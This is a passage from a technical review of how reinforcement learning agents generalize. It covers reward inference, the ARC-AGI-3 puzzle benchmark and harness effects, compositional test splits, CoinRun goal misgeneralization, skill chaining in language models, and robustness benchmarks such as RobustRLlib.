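Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, show that some failures come from the translation of the reward into a prompt. Linear regression tries to fit all states equally well. If only a few states earn a high reward, it may fit the many unimportant states and get the important ones wrong. Tu and colleagues prove a limit on how much return this costs:

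$$\text{Return lost}\le\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1\cdot\lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty$$

Here Δr is the error in the reconstructed reward, and its norm is the largest error at any state. ΔM is the difference between the states the agent visits and those an optimal agent would visit. The loss is zero if either term is zero. The loop example works even though the reconstructed reward is wrong, because the agent visits the same states as an optimal one.

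The method starts from the regression weights and adjusts them to widen the difference between high-reward and low-reward states, while staying close to the original fit. The policy network itself doesn't change. In one maze task for a four-legged robot, success with forward-backward representations rose from 77.5% to 88.8%, so the network could evidently produce the right behavior more often than it did with the old prompts. In another maze, success fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. The adjustment improved 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, but better prompts still can't add a distinction that the features don't represent.

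### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that tests whether an agent can work out an unexplained goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent observes a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The official instructions state that the agent is playing a game and has to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

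There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are deliberately outside the distribution of the public ones, with harder puzzles and mostly different rules. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

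The score measures efficiency. For each level that the agent completes, the score is

$$\min\left(1.15,\;\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2$$

The human figure comes from a roughly median performer among the test participants who completed the level. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent with a total of 63% could have solved every level using about 26% more actions than the human baseline, so the total isn't the percentage of games solved.

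#### Scores in late 2026

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. AI systems have thus matched the human baseline on games whose goals they were not told.

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

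| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best Standard score, 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The two settings kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

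When nobody states the goal, the agent has to infer it from what has happened so far, so it does worse if it loses its earlier reasoning. Because the models are the same, the columns differ mainly in memory. The first official tests used neither of these two harnesses, so part of the rise since March comes from new harnesses.

Whether the test is zero-shot depends on what counts as an episode, because agents carry what they learn from one level to the next. Kirk and colleagues allow adjustment within an episode, so the test is zero-shot if a whole game is one episode, but not if each level is. Either way, every action the agent takes while exploring counts against its score.

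#### The role of reinforcement learning

The leading systems are language models, which developers usually pretrain on text and then train with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning therefore probably contributed to these scores, but the scores don't show how much. The models also differ from the other agents in this section, which learned to act mainly in the environments where researchers tested them.

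The ARC Prize competition provides more detail on some systems, because entrants must run their agents on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses an open language model that tries short series of actions, then writes confirmed and rejected rules into files for later use. It doesn't train on the test games. One of the selected entries switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning after six hours of the nine-hour run. Frieder attributes the results to a combination of many design and training choices, so they don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning by itself.

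It is also hard to say how new the games are to a commercial model. Developers could generate millions of similar games and train on them, and the foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. One piece of evidence is that Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' color numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. Keeping games private makes it harder for models to memorize specific answers, but developers can still train them on similar games.

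People can also build knowledge of the games into a harness. With a harness that researchers designed using three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3.

Even a perfect score on a new game can't be attributed to the reward component alone, because the game has new rules of movement, layouts and objects as well as new goals. To isolate the goal, a designer would have to keep one game's rules and change only what ends a level.

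### Progress since the 2023 survey

Kirk and colleagues called for benchmarks that vary the reward, and researchers have partly met that call. Reward-free methods now have standard tests in which only the reward changes, and *Building2Building* provides such tests for heating and cooling systems. The reward-free tests mostly reuse older control tasks, such as standing, walking and running. Researchers had usually trained a separate agent for each of these, although they could have tested one agent on all three.

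New target positions within a trained area are the most thoroughly tested case, and agents have handled them in mazes and with robot arms. New types of task have also been tested, but the effect of the new reward is hard to isolate in those tests. Meta-World's tests let agents adapt and also introduce new objects, while ARC-AGI-3 changes nearly everything at once.

The largest omission is extrapolation along an ordered scale. None of the tests above raises a target speed or an energy penalty step by step beyond the trained range while holding everything else fixed. A researcher could easily build such a test by training a walking robot on target speeds of 1 to 3 meters per second, then testing it at 2, 3.5, 4 and 5. A reference agent trained on the higher speeds would show whether the robot's body can move that fast. Running the test once with the target speed given as a number and once with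 it conveyed through reward samples would show whether failures come from the new goal or from how the robot learned about it.

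## Testing new combinations of familiar values

An agent may have seen every value in a test and still fail because it never saw them together. To test for this, a researcher has to control both which values appear in training and which appear together. Kirk and colleagues point out that this requires a controllable environment, because it is hard to confirm that a combination is new in an environment like Procgen, which lacks that control.

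### Building the split

Suppose a robot has to pick up five kinds of object, in any of five colors and on any of four tables, which makes 100 combinations. The researcher chooses a base case, such as a white mug on a wooden table, and changes one factor at a time. Changing the color gives four more combinations, changing the object gives four, and changing the table gives three. The robot trains on these 11 and the base case, leaving 88 combinations for testing.

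Of those 88, 40 differ from the base case in two factors (a red box on the wooden table) and 48 differ in all three (a red box on a steel table). The researcher should score the 40 separately, because they show which pairs of factors cause trouble. The researcher also needs the success rate on each of the 12 training combinations. If the robot can't pick up a white box from the wooden table, its failure with a red box is little evidence that the combination is the problem.

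A staircase design also changes one factor per step, but it keeps each change. The first five steps of the two designs might look like this:

| Step | One factor at a time | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White mug, wooden table | White mug, wooden table |
| 2 | Red mug, wooden table | Red mug, wooden table |
| 3 | White box, wooden table | Red box, wooden table |
| 4 | White mug, steel table | Red box, steel table |
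| 5 | Blue mug, wooden table | Blue box, steel table |

After 12 steps, both designs have covered every value and 25 of the 65 possible pairs. But in the first design every pair includes a value from the base case, so the robot never trains with a red box or with a box on a steel table. The friction and gravity example had the same weakness, because two rules for grip could not be told apart when training reduced one factor at a time.

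A fair comparison of the two designs requires test combinations that neither design uses. The designs share their first two combinations, so together they use 22, which leaves 78 for testing.

### What changing factors together adds

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared these designs with several others. They studied imitation learning, so their success rates are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The logic of the designs carries over better, because trial and error can move a robot's arm to new positions but can't change the color of a mug.

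In simulation, the object's position, the object's texture, the table's texture, the camera position and the distracting objects could each take ten values. When only two of these factors varied, there were 100 combinations, but about 20 factor changes were enough to cover every value. Policies trained that way often performed nearly as well as policies trained on all 100 combinations. The staircase strategy was slightly better than changing one factor at a time.

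When all five factors varied, there were 100,000 combinations and success was lower overall. Only the staircase design now did much better than picking combinations at random. It was also the only one that improved much when the researchers doubled the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 without adding factor changes.

Gao and colleagues then had a real robot arm put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Five factors with four values each made 1,024 combinations. Changing one factor at a time covered 16 of them, with ten demonstrations for each. The test used 90 new combinations that differed from the base case in exactly two factors:

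| Training data | Successes out of 90 |
|---|---|
| One factor at a time, plus an earlier robot dataset | 59 |
| One factor at a time, without the earlier dataset | 28 |
| Base case only, plus the earlier dataset | 22 |

Neither source of data was enough on its own. The earlier dataset, BridgeData V2, makes the result harder to classify because it may contain some of the "new" combinations in other kitchens.

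Success varied widely between pairs of factors, which an average over all pairs would hide. The robot succeeded 8 times in 9 when a new type of fork was paired with any other change, but only 2 times in 9 when a new fork position was paired with a new table height. Gao and colleagues suggest that position and height both change the grasp the robot needs, so combining them requires a movement it has never made. A new table texture mostly requires the robot to ignore the change.

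In two other kitchens, the staircase policy succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts and the one-factor-at-a-time policy in 24. Without the earlier dataset, the staircase policy succeeded in 0 and the one-factor-at-a-time policy in 11. These kitchens also had new countertops and lighting, so the test mixed new combinations with new values. The case for the staircase design is therefore reasonable but not settled.

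### Robot tasks assembled from parts

CompoSuite applies the same idea to whole tasks in reinforcement learning. Each of its 256 simulated tasks combines one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacles and one of four objectives, such as pushing the object or putting it on a shelf. All the factors are cardinal. A held-out task can combine an arm, which affects the dynamics, with an objective, which affects the reward, so the tests span both components.

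*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides recordings of these tasks and standard ways to split them. Two of the splits test new combinations of familiar values. The first has 224 training tasks and 32 test tasks. Every task has 12 neighbors that differ from it in a single factor, and an average of 10 or 11 of a test task's neighbors would be in training. The second split is harder. It has 56 training tasks and tests the agent on 63 of the 64 tasks that use one particular arm, so the agent can have trained on only one task with that arm.

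Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, used the 64 tasks for one arm, with recordings of only 14. A test task had about two of its nine neighbors in training. At least six of the 48 pairs of values were also missing from training, because 14 tasks can cover at most 42.

One study compared two policies on 32 held-out tasks. In the first, the designers fixed the connections between the parts of the network for the arm, object, obstacle and objective. The second learned these connections from the data and succeeded about twice as often.

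Pham and colleagues also trained a generative model to produce artificial recordings of the held-out tasks, then trained a policy for each task on those recordings. When a policy succeeded often enough, they added its artificial data to the training set for the next round. After four rounds, the success rate rose by 22 percentage points to 55%. Because the researchers ran the policies in the held-out tasks during every round and kept the best ones, this result isn't zero-shot in Kirk and colleagues' sense.

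### Why CausalWorld's protocols miss this cell

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) seems well suited to testing combinations because a researcher can set almost any property of its blocks, floor and robot. It divides each property's range into two parts, A and B. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in B. Each of its 12 protocols draws values for some properties from A or B at the start of an episode and leaves the rest at their defaults.

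They trained 180 agents, one for each combination of three algorithms, four kinds of task, three training regimes and five random seeds. The first regime kept everything at its default value, the second varied only the goal's position and orientation within A, and the third varied everything within A at once.

On the pushing task, agents trained in the default regime handled new starting positions of the block but did badly with new goals. Agents trained with varied goals handled new goals within A well. Agents trained with everything varied learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps, so their test scores are weak evidence about generalization.

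None of this tests combinatorial interpolation. Any non-default friction is a new value for an agent that trained with default friction only. If an agent trained on everything in A at once, every combination within A is ordinary interpolation. Values from B are new to all the agents.

A researcher could still run the missing test in this environment by training an agent with friction varied within A at the default block mass, and with block mass varied within A at the default friction, then testing it with both away from their defaults. A reference agent trained with both varying would show whether the combined task is learnable, which is a concern given the third regime's results.

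### Unseen pairings in language

New combinations are easy to specify in language. *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, introduces BabyAI++, a grid world with colored floor tiles. Some tiles end the episode, some swap the left and right commands, and some are sticky or slippery. The effect of each color changes from episode to episode, and the agent gets a written description of what each color does.

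In one level, blue tiles could be traps or swap left and right during training, while green tiles could be slippery or swap left and right. A green trap is then a new pairing of a familiar color with a familiar effect. An agent that reads the description can avoid the trap, but one that has only memorized what green tiles tend to do will walk into it.

Cao and colleagues report a "huge performance drop" for existing methods on unseen pairings. Their own method, which links each sentence of the description to the matching places on the map, generalized better. The test levels allow all pairings, including those seen in training, so the average score understates the effect of the new ones. Training success with reinforcement learning ranged from 99.7% in the easiest level to 40.5% in the hardest, so in some levels the agents had not mastered even the familiar pairings.

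It is better to score familiar and unseen combinations separately in the same environment. *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023) does this with agents that follow instructions about color and shape. In a more complex environment, agents that learned colors and shapes separately before learning to combine them earned a reward of 5.5 on both familiar and unseen combinations. Agents that trained only on combinations did not match these scores, even when they had the same number of episodes on combinations. Because the two scores are equal, the new combinations were apparently no harder for the best agents than the familiar ones.

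Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023) applied the idea in a more realistic setting, a simulated kitchen where a reinforcement learning agent must follow held-out instructions.

### The moved coin in CoinRun

The best-known failure on a new combination comes from CoinRun, an environment built to test agents on new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

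For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran skillfully to the right end, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

The reward rule was the same in training and testing. What changed was a correlation between two familiar features:

| Place in the level | With the coin | Without the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | Training | Test |
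| Anywhere else | Test | Training and test |

"Go to the coin" and "go to the right end" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. Running right was probably easier to learn. Generating more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin would have been at the right end in all of them.

Whether the coin test counts as combinatorial interpolation depends on the choice of factors. If "coin" and "right end" are separate features, the test recombines familiar values. But if the coin's position is a single factor, the test is extrapolation, because training covered only one value. The first description explains the failure better, but an author should give both.

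#### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, from a failure of capability, in which it dies or gets stuck. A low score alone can't separate them. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

A failure is goal misgeneralization if reward is low but the agent's paths are, on average, more probable if a goal-directed agent produced them than if an arbitrary rule for choosing actions did. The first probability is averaged over possible goals, and the second over possible rules.

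They checked this on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the old goal location were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they counted how often agents missed the coin and reached the end.

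Even that count needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later article on the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

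Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents had learned instead of "go to the coin." The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, agents went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where they reached it. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

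#### Breaking the correlation in training

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often in testing, and larger shares reduced the misses further. The test also moves to a different cell of the taxonomy, because training now included coins in the middle of a level and only the levels themselves were new. The result shows how few examples it takes to separate the two rules, but not that agents can work out the right rule without them.

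*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication with a more demanding test. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level then found coins placed anywhere in the level. Most of the test positions were outside the training range, so a little variation in training was enough for the agents to generalize well beyond that range.

The amount of variation needed in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and found that the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

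Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which answer is right. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a failure only if the designer wanted the agents to seek lines. Before such a test, designers should write down which feature the reward is meant to follow and check that at least some training contexts separate it from the others.

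### Joining trajectories and chaining skills

Researchers use words such as "compositional" and "combinatorial" for two other abilities that don't involve new combinations of context factors.

The first is trajectory stitching. Suppose the warehouse robot learns from recordings. Some show trips from the loading dock to a junction, and others show trips from the junction to shelf 9, but none shows the whole route. The robot can join the two pieces because they share a state, the junction. The benchmark OGBench includes such tests for agents that learn from recordings to reach given goals. The building, lighting and floor can stay the same, so success doesn't show that the robot could handle a slippery floor and dim light together. Those conditions occur at the same time, so the robot can't combine them by joining recordings at a shared state.

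The second is chaining skills. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) introduces RoboCombine, a benchmark in which robot policies train on single skills and then have to perform two in a given order. It has 19 pairs of skills with 20 attempts at each, and an attempt succeeds only if the robot completes both skills in that order.

A robot that performs two skills well separately can still fail when told to do one after the other, because the first may leave the arm or the objects in positions from which it never practiced the second. To check whether these new initial states are the problem, a researcher can save the states in which the first skill ends and test the second skill from them, with an instruction for that skill only. If the robot still fails, the new initial states are enough to explain the failure. If it succeeds, the difficulty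 is in following the longer instruction or switching between skills.

### Skill combinations in language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning raise a similar question, because developers can't train them on every sequence of steps a user might need. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on lists, trees and other data structures. An atomic task asks for one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. A compound task asks for several in a row, so the model has to apply each operation to the result of the previous one.

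They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on atomic tasks only and another on compound tasks only, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. There were three levels of difficulty:

| Compound task | After atomic training | After compound training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated insertions | Marginal gains | Clear gains |
| Insertions mixed with deletions | Little or no gain | Clear gains |
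| Separate branches of work that have to be merged | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero | Much better, but falls sharply with length |

Training on compound tasks also preserved or improved performance on atomic ones. Transfer therefore worked well only from compound tasks to atomic ones. In the branching task, all the models performed the single operations nearly perfectly, so a lack of basic skill can't explain the failures.

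He et al. give two reasons. First, errors compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 30 dependent steps without a mistake only about 55% of the time. Second, the intermediate results of a long task may look unlike anything in the atomic training problems, much as a robot's first skill may leave it in an unfamiliar position.

Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on mixed insertions and deletions. All three models are far smaller than the leading systems, so the effect may differ in size in those systems. He et al. also cite Yuan et al., in which models learned to nest string functions through reinforcement learning. Models can evidently learn to combine skills, but training on the separate skills did not reliably teach them to do so.

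#### Moving the combination into the harness

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, got better results by changing the harness, which is the software around the model. In an ordinary harness, the model receives its whole history at every step, so longer tasks give it longer and less familiar inputs. Their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, keeps the long input outside the model. The model writes a program that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model and combines the answers.

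Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In one case, the training texts were 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long and the test texts were 256,000. With a recursive harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training but improved less on the long tasks.

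The recursive harness also transferred best between subjects. For example, the model trained on finding texts with a similar writing style and was tested on finding similar mathematics problems, with the work divided up in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that a task can be "locally in-distribution." The whole task is unlike anything in training, but each call to the model receives a familiar kind of input. In terms of context factors, length is extrapolation for the whole task but close to interpolation for each call. They tested part of this explanation on a task whose pieces have known answers, and accuracy on the pieces was similarly high in training and testing.

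The harness had to suit the task. A harness that let the model write programs, but not call other models from them, did well when code alone could solve the problem but struggled when every piece of the input had to be read. In another harness, the model learned habits, such as reading a fixed set of passages, that worked on short inputs but failed on long ones.

These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues. When a model labels a thousand short passages, each label is independent, so one mistake doesn't affect the others. In a chain of insertions and deletions, each step depends on the earlier ones, and the models of He and colleagues had to keep track of the intermediate results themselves.

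#### How far the analogy goes

Researchers can list skills, as they can context factors, then train on some combinations and hold out others. In both cases, the result depends on whether training showed how the parts affect one another. Compound training showed this for list operations, the staircase showed it for colors and tables, and a few moved coins showed it in CoinRun.

Skills usually come one after another, so a harness can separate them and give each to a model that can already perform it. Context factors can't be separated this way because they all apply throughout the episode. In a dim, slippery warehouse, for example, if low friction means that a robot must brake earlier and dim light means that it sees obstacles later, it has to deal with both at every step.

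Evidence from language models is therefore most relevant to robots that must carry out new sequences of familiar tasks. Experiments that hold out combinations of lighting, friction and layout provide more relevant evidence about how robots handle those combinations.

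## Judging whether a result carries over to other changes

Nobody can test an agent under every possible change. If success in one cell of the taxonomy reliably predicted success in the others, researchers could run only the easiest test, and the labels would have little practical use. To check this, researchers have to test the same agents under several kinds of change and compare the results.

### Recolored scenes and moved cameras

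In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained image-based agents in one fixed scene per task, then tested them zero-shot in altered scenes. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. The color test changes the background, the objects' colors and the table's texture. The camera test changes the camera's position, angle and field of view.

Wibowo and colleagues later calculated how much of its training success each method lost. They read the training scores off the published learning curves, so the losses are approximate. On the harder version of each test, the results were:

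| Method | Training success (%) | Success after color change (%) | Loss | Success after camera change (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 30% | 16 | 81% |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 64% | 51 | 43% |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 45% | 13 | 81% |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 55% | 10 | 81% |
| CURL | 86 | 0.6 | 99% | 23 | 73% |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 22 | 76% |

PIE-G, which uses a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, did best after the color change but lost about 81% of its success when the camera moved. SGQN did best after the camera change but lost about 64% of its success when the colors changed. SGQN learns which pixels matter for each decision, and Yuan and colleagues think this makes it more sensitive to the shape and position of objects.

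The results carried over better on the easier versions. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Across the six methods, it is about 0.6 between the easier color and camera tests and about −0.3 between the harder ones. Six methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who ran only the easier tests would have trusted the ranking too much.

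Kirk and colleagues would put both tests in the same cell, observation with extrapolation, so a good result on one test may not carry over to another in the same cell. Wibowo and colleagues' scheme separates the two, but it also separates recolored scenes from a third test, which uses video backgrounds and moving lights. On the harder version of that third test, all five methods with a listed score came within 4 points of their scores on recolored scenes, so a scheme can also separate changes that agents handle about equally well.

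A ranking of methods can also carry over to another change even though the gaps in return between them mostly disappear. In tasks with a robot arm, PIE-G had a return of 305 after a change of background, while DrQ-v2, which isn't designed to handle visual changes, had 48. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the arm with other arm models, the returns were 103 and 76. The four methods designed for visual changes took the top four places in both tests, but with the new arms all seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their training return.

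### Equal noise in observations and actions

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, added random noise to HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged robot. They trained an agent with PPO without noise, then tested it with noise in either its observations or its actions. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns:

| Noise during the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
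| None | 0 | 5,751 | |
| Observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

It would be easy to conclude that the agent handles changed actions better than changed observations, but equal noise isn't necessarily an equally strong change. HalfCheetah's observation contains 17 numbers, including joint angles and speeds, and its action contains six motor commands. Suppose the policy calculates one command as a weighted sum of the 17 readings, with weights w<sub>i</sub>. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the error in the command has a standard deviation of

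$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{17} w_i^2}$$

If every weight is 1, observation noise of 0.10 gives the command an error of about 0.41, four times the error from adding the same noise directly to the command. Setting every weight to 0.1 reduces the error to 0.04. A real policy is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it can also amplify or dampen noise.

Whether an error is large also depends on the reading's units and normal range. An error of 0.10 is large for a joint angle that normally varies by 0.2 but trivial for a speed that varies by 10. RobustRLlib, the software library of Chen and colleagues, has an option that scales the noise to each reading's normal spread. This makes the readings comparable with one another, but not with the motor commands.

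Gu and colleagues also trained agents with the noise already present. Performance fell especially fast when the noise appeared only in testing. The component and the amount of noise were the same in both cases, so the result also depended on how the test values related to the training values.

A third experiment added noise to the rewards during training and removed it for testing. These agents scored 18% and 10% higher than the ordinary agent. The figures compare agents with different training. They don't measure how one finished agent copes with a changed reward, so they aren't comparable to the losses in the table.

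### Five shifts in one grid world

Wibowo and colleagues ran their own experiment in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting any of ten obstacles. They trained agents with three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) for 400 episodes and introduced one shift after episode 250:

- **Initial state:** The agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
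- **Observation:** The agent's local view shifts by one cell along both axes.
- **Dynamics:** The obstacles move one cell at every step.
- **Reward:** The penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1, the reward for reaching the goal also falls from 10 to 1, and each move costs more.
- **Policy implementation:** The software rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action.

The average success rates over five runs were:

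| Shift | DQN (%) | A2C (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shift | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| Initial state | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| Observation | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Dynamics | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| Reward | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Policy implementation | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

The algorithms' ranking under the observation shift is the exact reverse of their ranking under the dynamics shift, and each algorithm ranks first under at least one shift. However, results varied a lot between runs, and several of the differences between algorithms are small compared with that variation.

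The agents kept learning after each shift, so the experiment measures how well they adapt rather than their zero-shot performance. PPO was still improving when the shift came, which may explain why its success rate rose slightly even with a displaced view.

Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate effect of each shift, but their success rate is a moving average over the previous 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 2 percentage points. A zero-shot version of the experiment would freeze each agent after episode 250 and run many test episodes under each shift.

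### What the RobustRLlib comparison tested

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in October 2026. They implemented 17 algorithms designed for robustness and 6 standard ones, and used 273 perturbation settings, each a particular change at a particular size.

The main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the settings, in four levels of severity. For example, gravity for the walking robots was 0.9 or 1.1 times its usual value at the mildest level and 0.6 or 1.4 times at the most severe. On a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference, the robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

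Although the main comparison covers 220 settings, it tests only one of Kirk and colleagues' four components, the dynamics. In 212 of the settings, a physical property such as gravity, friction or motor strength changes. The other eight alter the agent's actions, which Kirk and colleagues also count as dynamics.

It still offers a useful check on carry-over, because designers built some of the algorithms for other components. The table shows how much three groups of algorithms gained over the standard algorithms they extend, with 95% intervals:

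| Group | Gain in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learn by trial and error, with varied physics or disturbing forces in training | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Learn by trial and error, with protection against altered observations or misleading correlations | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Learn from fixed data, with a generative model of future states | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

The second group gained almost as much as the first, even though every test changed the dynamics. Protection against one kind of change therefore seems to help somewhat with another. But some of the second group's gain may come from longer training. Two of its three algorithms trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, the algorithm they extend, trained for only 2 million.

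Another 44 settings test the sources of change separately on Hopper, the one-legged robot. Among algorithms that learn by trial and error, DR-SAC, which trains with randomly varied physics, did best under changed dynamics and delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an opponent that corrupts its observations, did best under changed observations and actions. Among algorithms that learn from fixed data, the best performer depended on the source of change.

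Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method claims to target does not reliably predict its strengths, but these results support a somewhat weaker claim. DR-SAC and ATLA-SA-PPO each led under the change they were built for and under one other change. A method's stated target may therefore predict one of its strengths reasonably well and the rest poorly.

### A procedure for judging a claim

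A buyer who is told that a warehouse robot is "robust to distribution shift" should first ask for both its test performance and its generalization gap, because either can mislead without the other. In the driving tasks of Yuan and colleagues, DrQ's return fell 40% in low light, from about 38 in training to 23. SRM's return fell 51%, from about 92 to 45, but was still almost twice DrQ's. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ's agent had learned to act in much the same way whatever the camera showed, which would explain why changing the image affected it less.

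Next, the buyer should ask for separate scores for each component and each relation to the training values, with a description of the physical change precise enough to show whether anything else changed. For instance, Yuan and colleagues also tested their driving agents on new road layouts. They describe the weather in that test as heavy rain at sunset in one passage, but as the same as in training in another. If the first description is right, the test combines a new layout with changed observations, and its score can't be attributed to a single component.

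The relation between test and training conditions has to be checked for each method, because two agents in the same test may have trained on different ranges. In Chen and colleagues' walking tasks, DR-SAC trained with gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times the usual value, while the standard algorithms trained only with the usual value. Gravity of 1.1 times the usual value is therefore at the edge of DR-SAC's training range but higher than any the standard algorithms trained with.

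The baseline needs the same care. The algorithms with a generative model scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm but only 2.5 above the algorithm they extend. Much of their apparent robustness came from that algorithm. Similarly, a seller who compares a new robot with a weak older one may be reporting general progress rather than better robustness to change.

The buyer should then check how severe the changes were. Labels such as "hard" have no common meaning across benchmarks, and the amount a change alters an image is a poor measure of its severity. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model that had learned from demonstrations to put a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level. A brightness change altered the images about seven times as much and had almost no effect on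 performance.

Measurements from the real machine give a more useful scale. On the robot used for the battery task, commands took effect after 83 milliseconds and had noise of 0.020 radians. Chen and colleagues placed these values at the second of four test levels, so the tests include conditions both milder and harsher than the real ones. For the warehouse robot, the buyer could measure friction on the warehouse floors and ask for results at that value, above and below it, and at the worst value the robot is likely to encounter.

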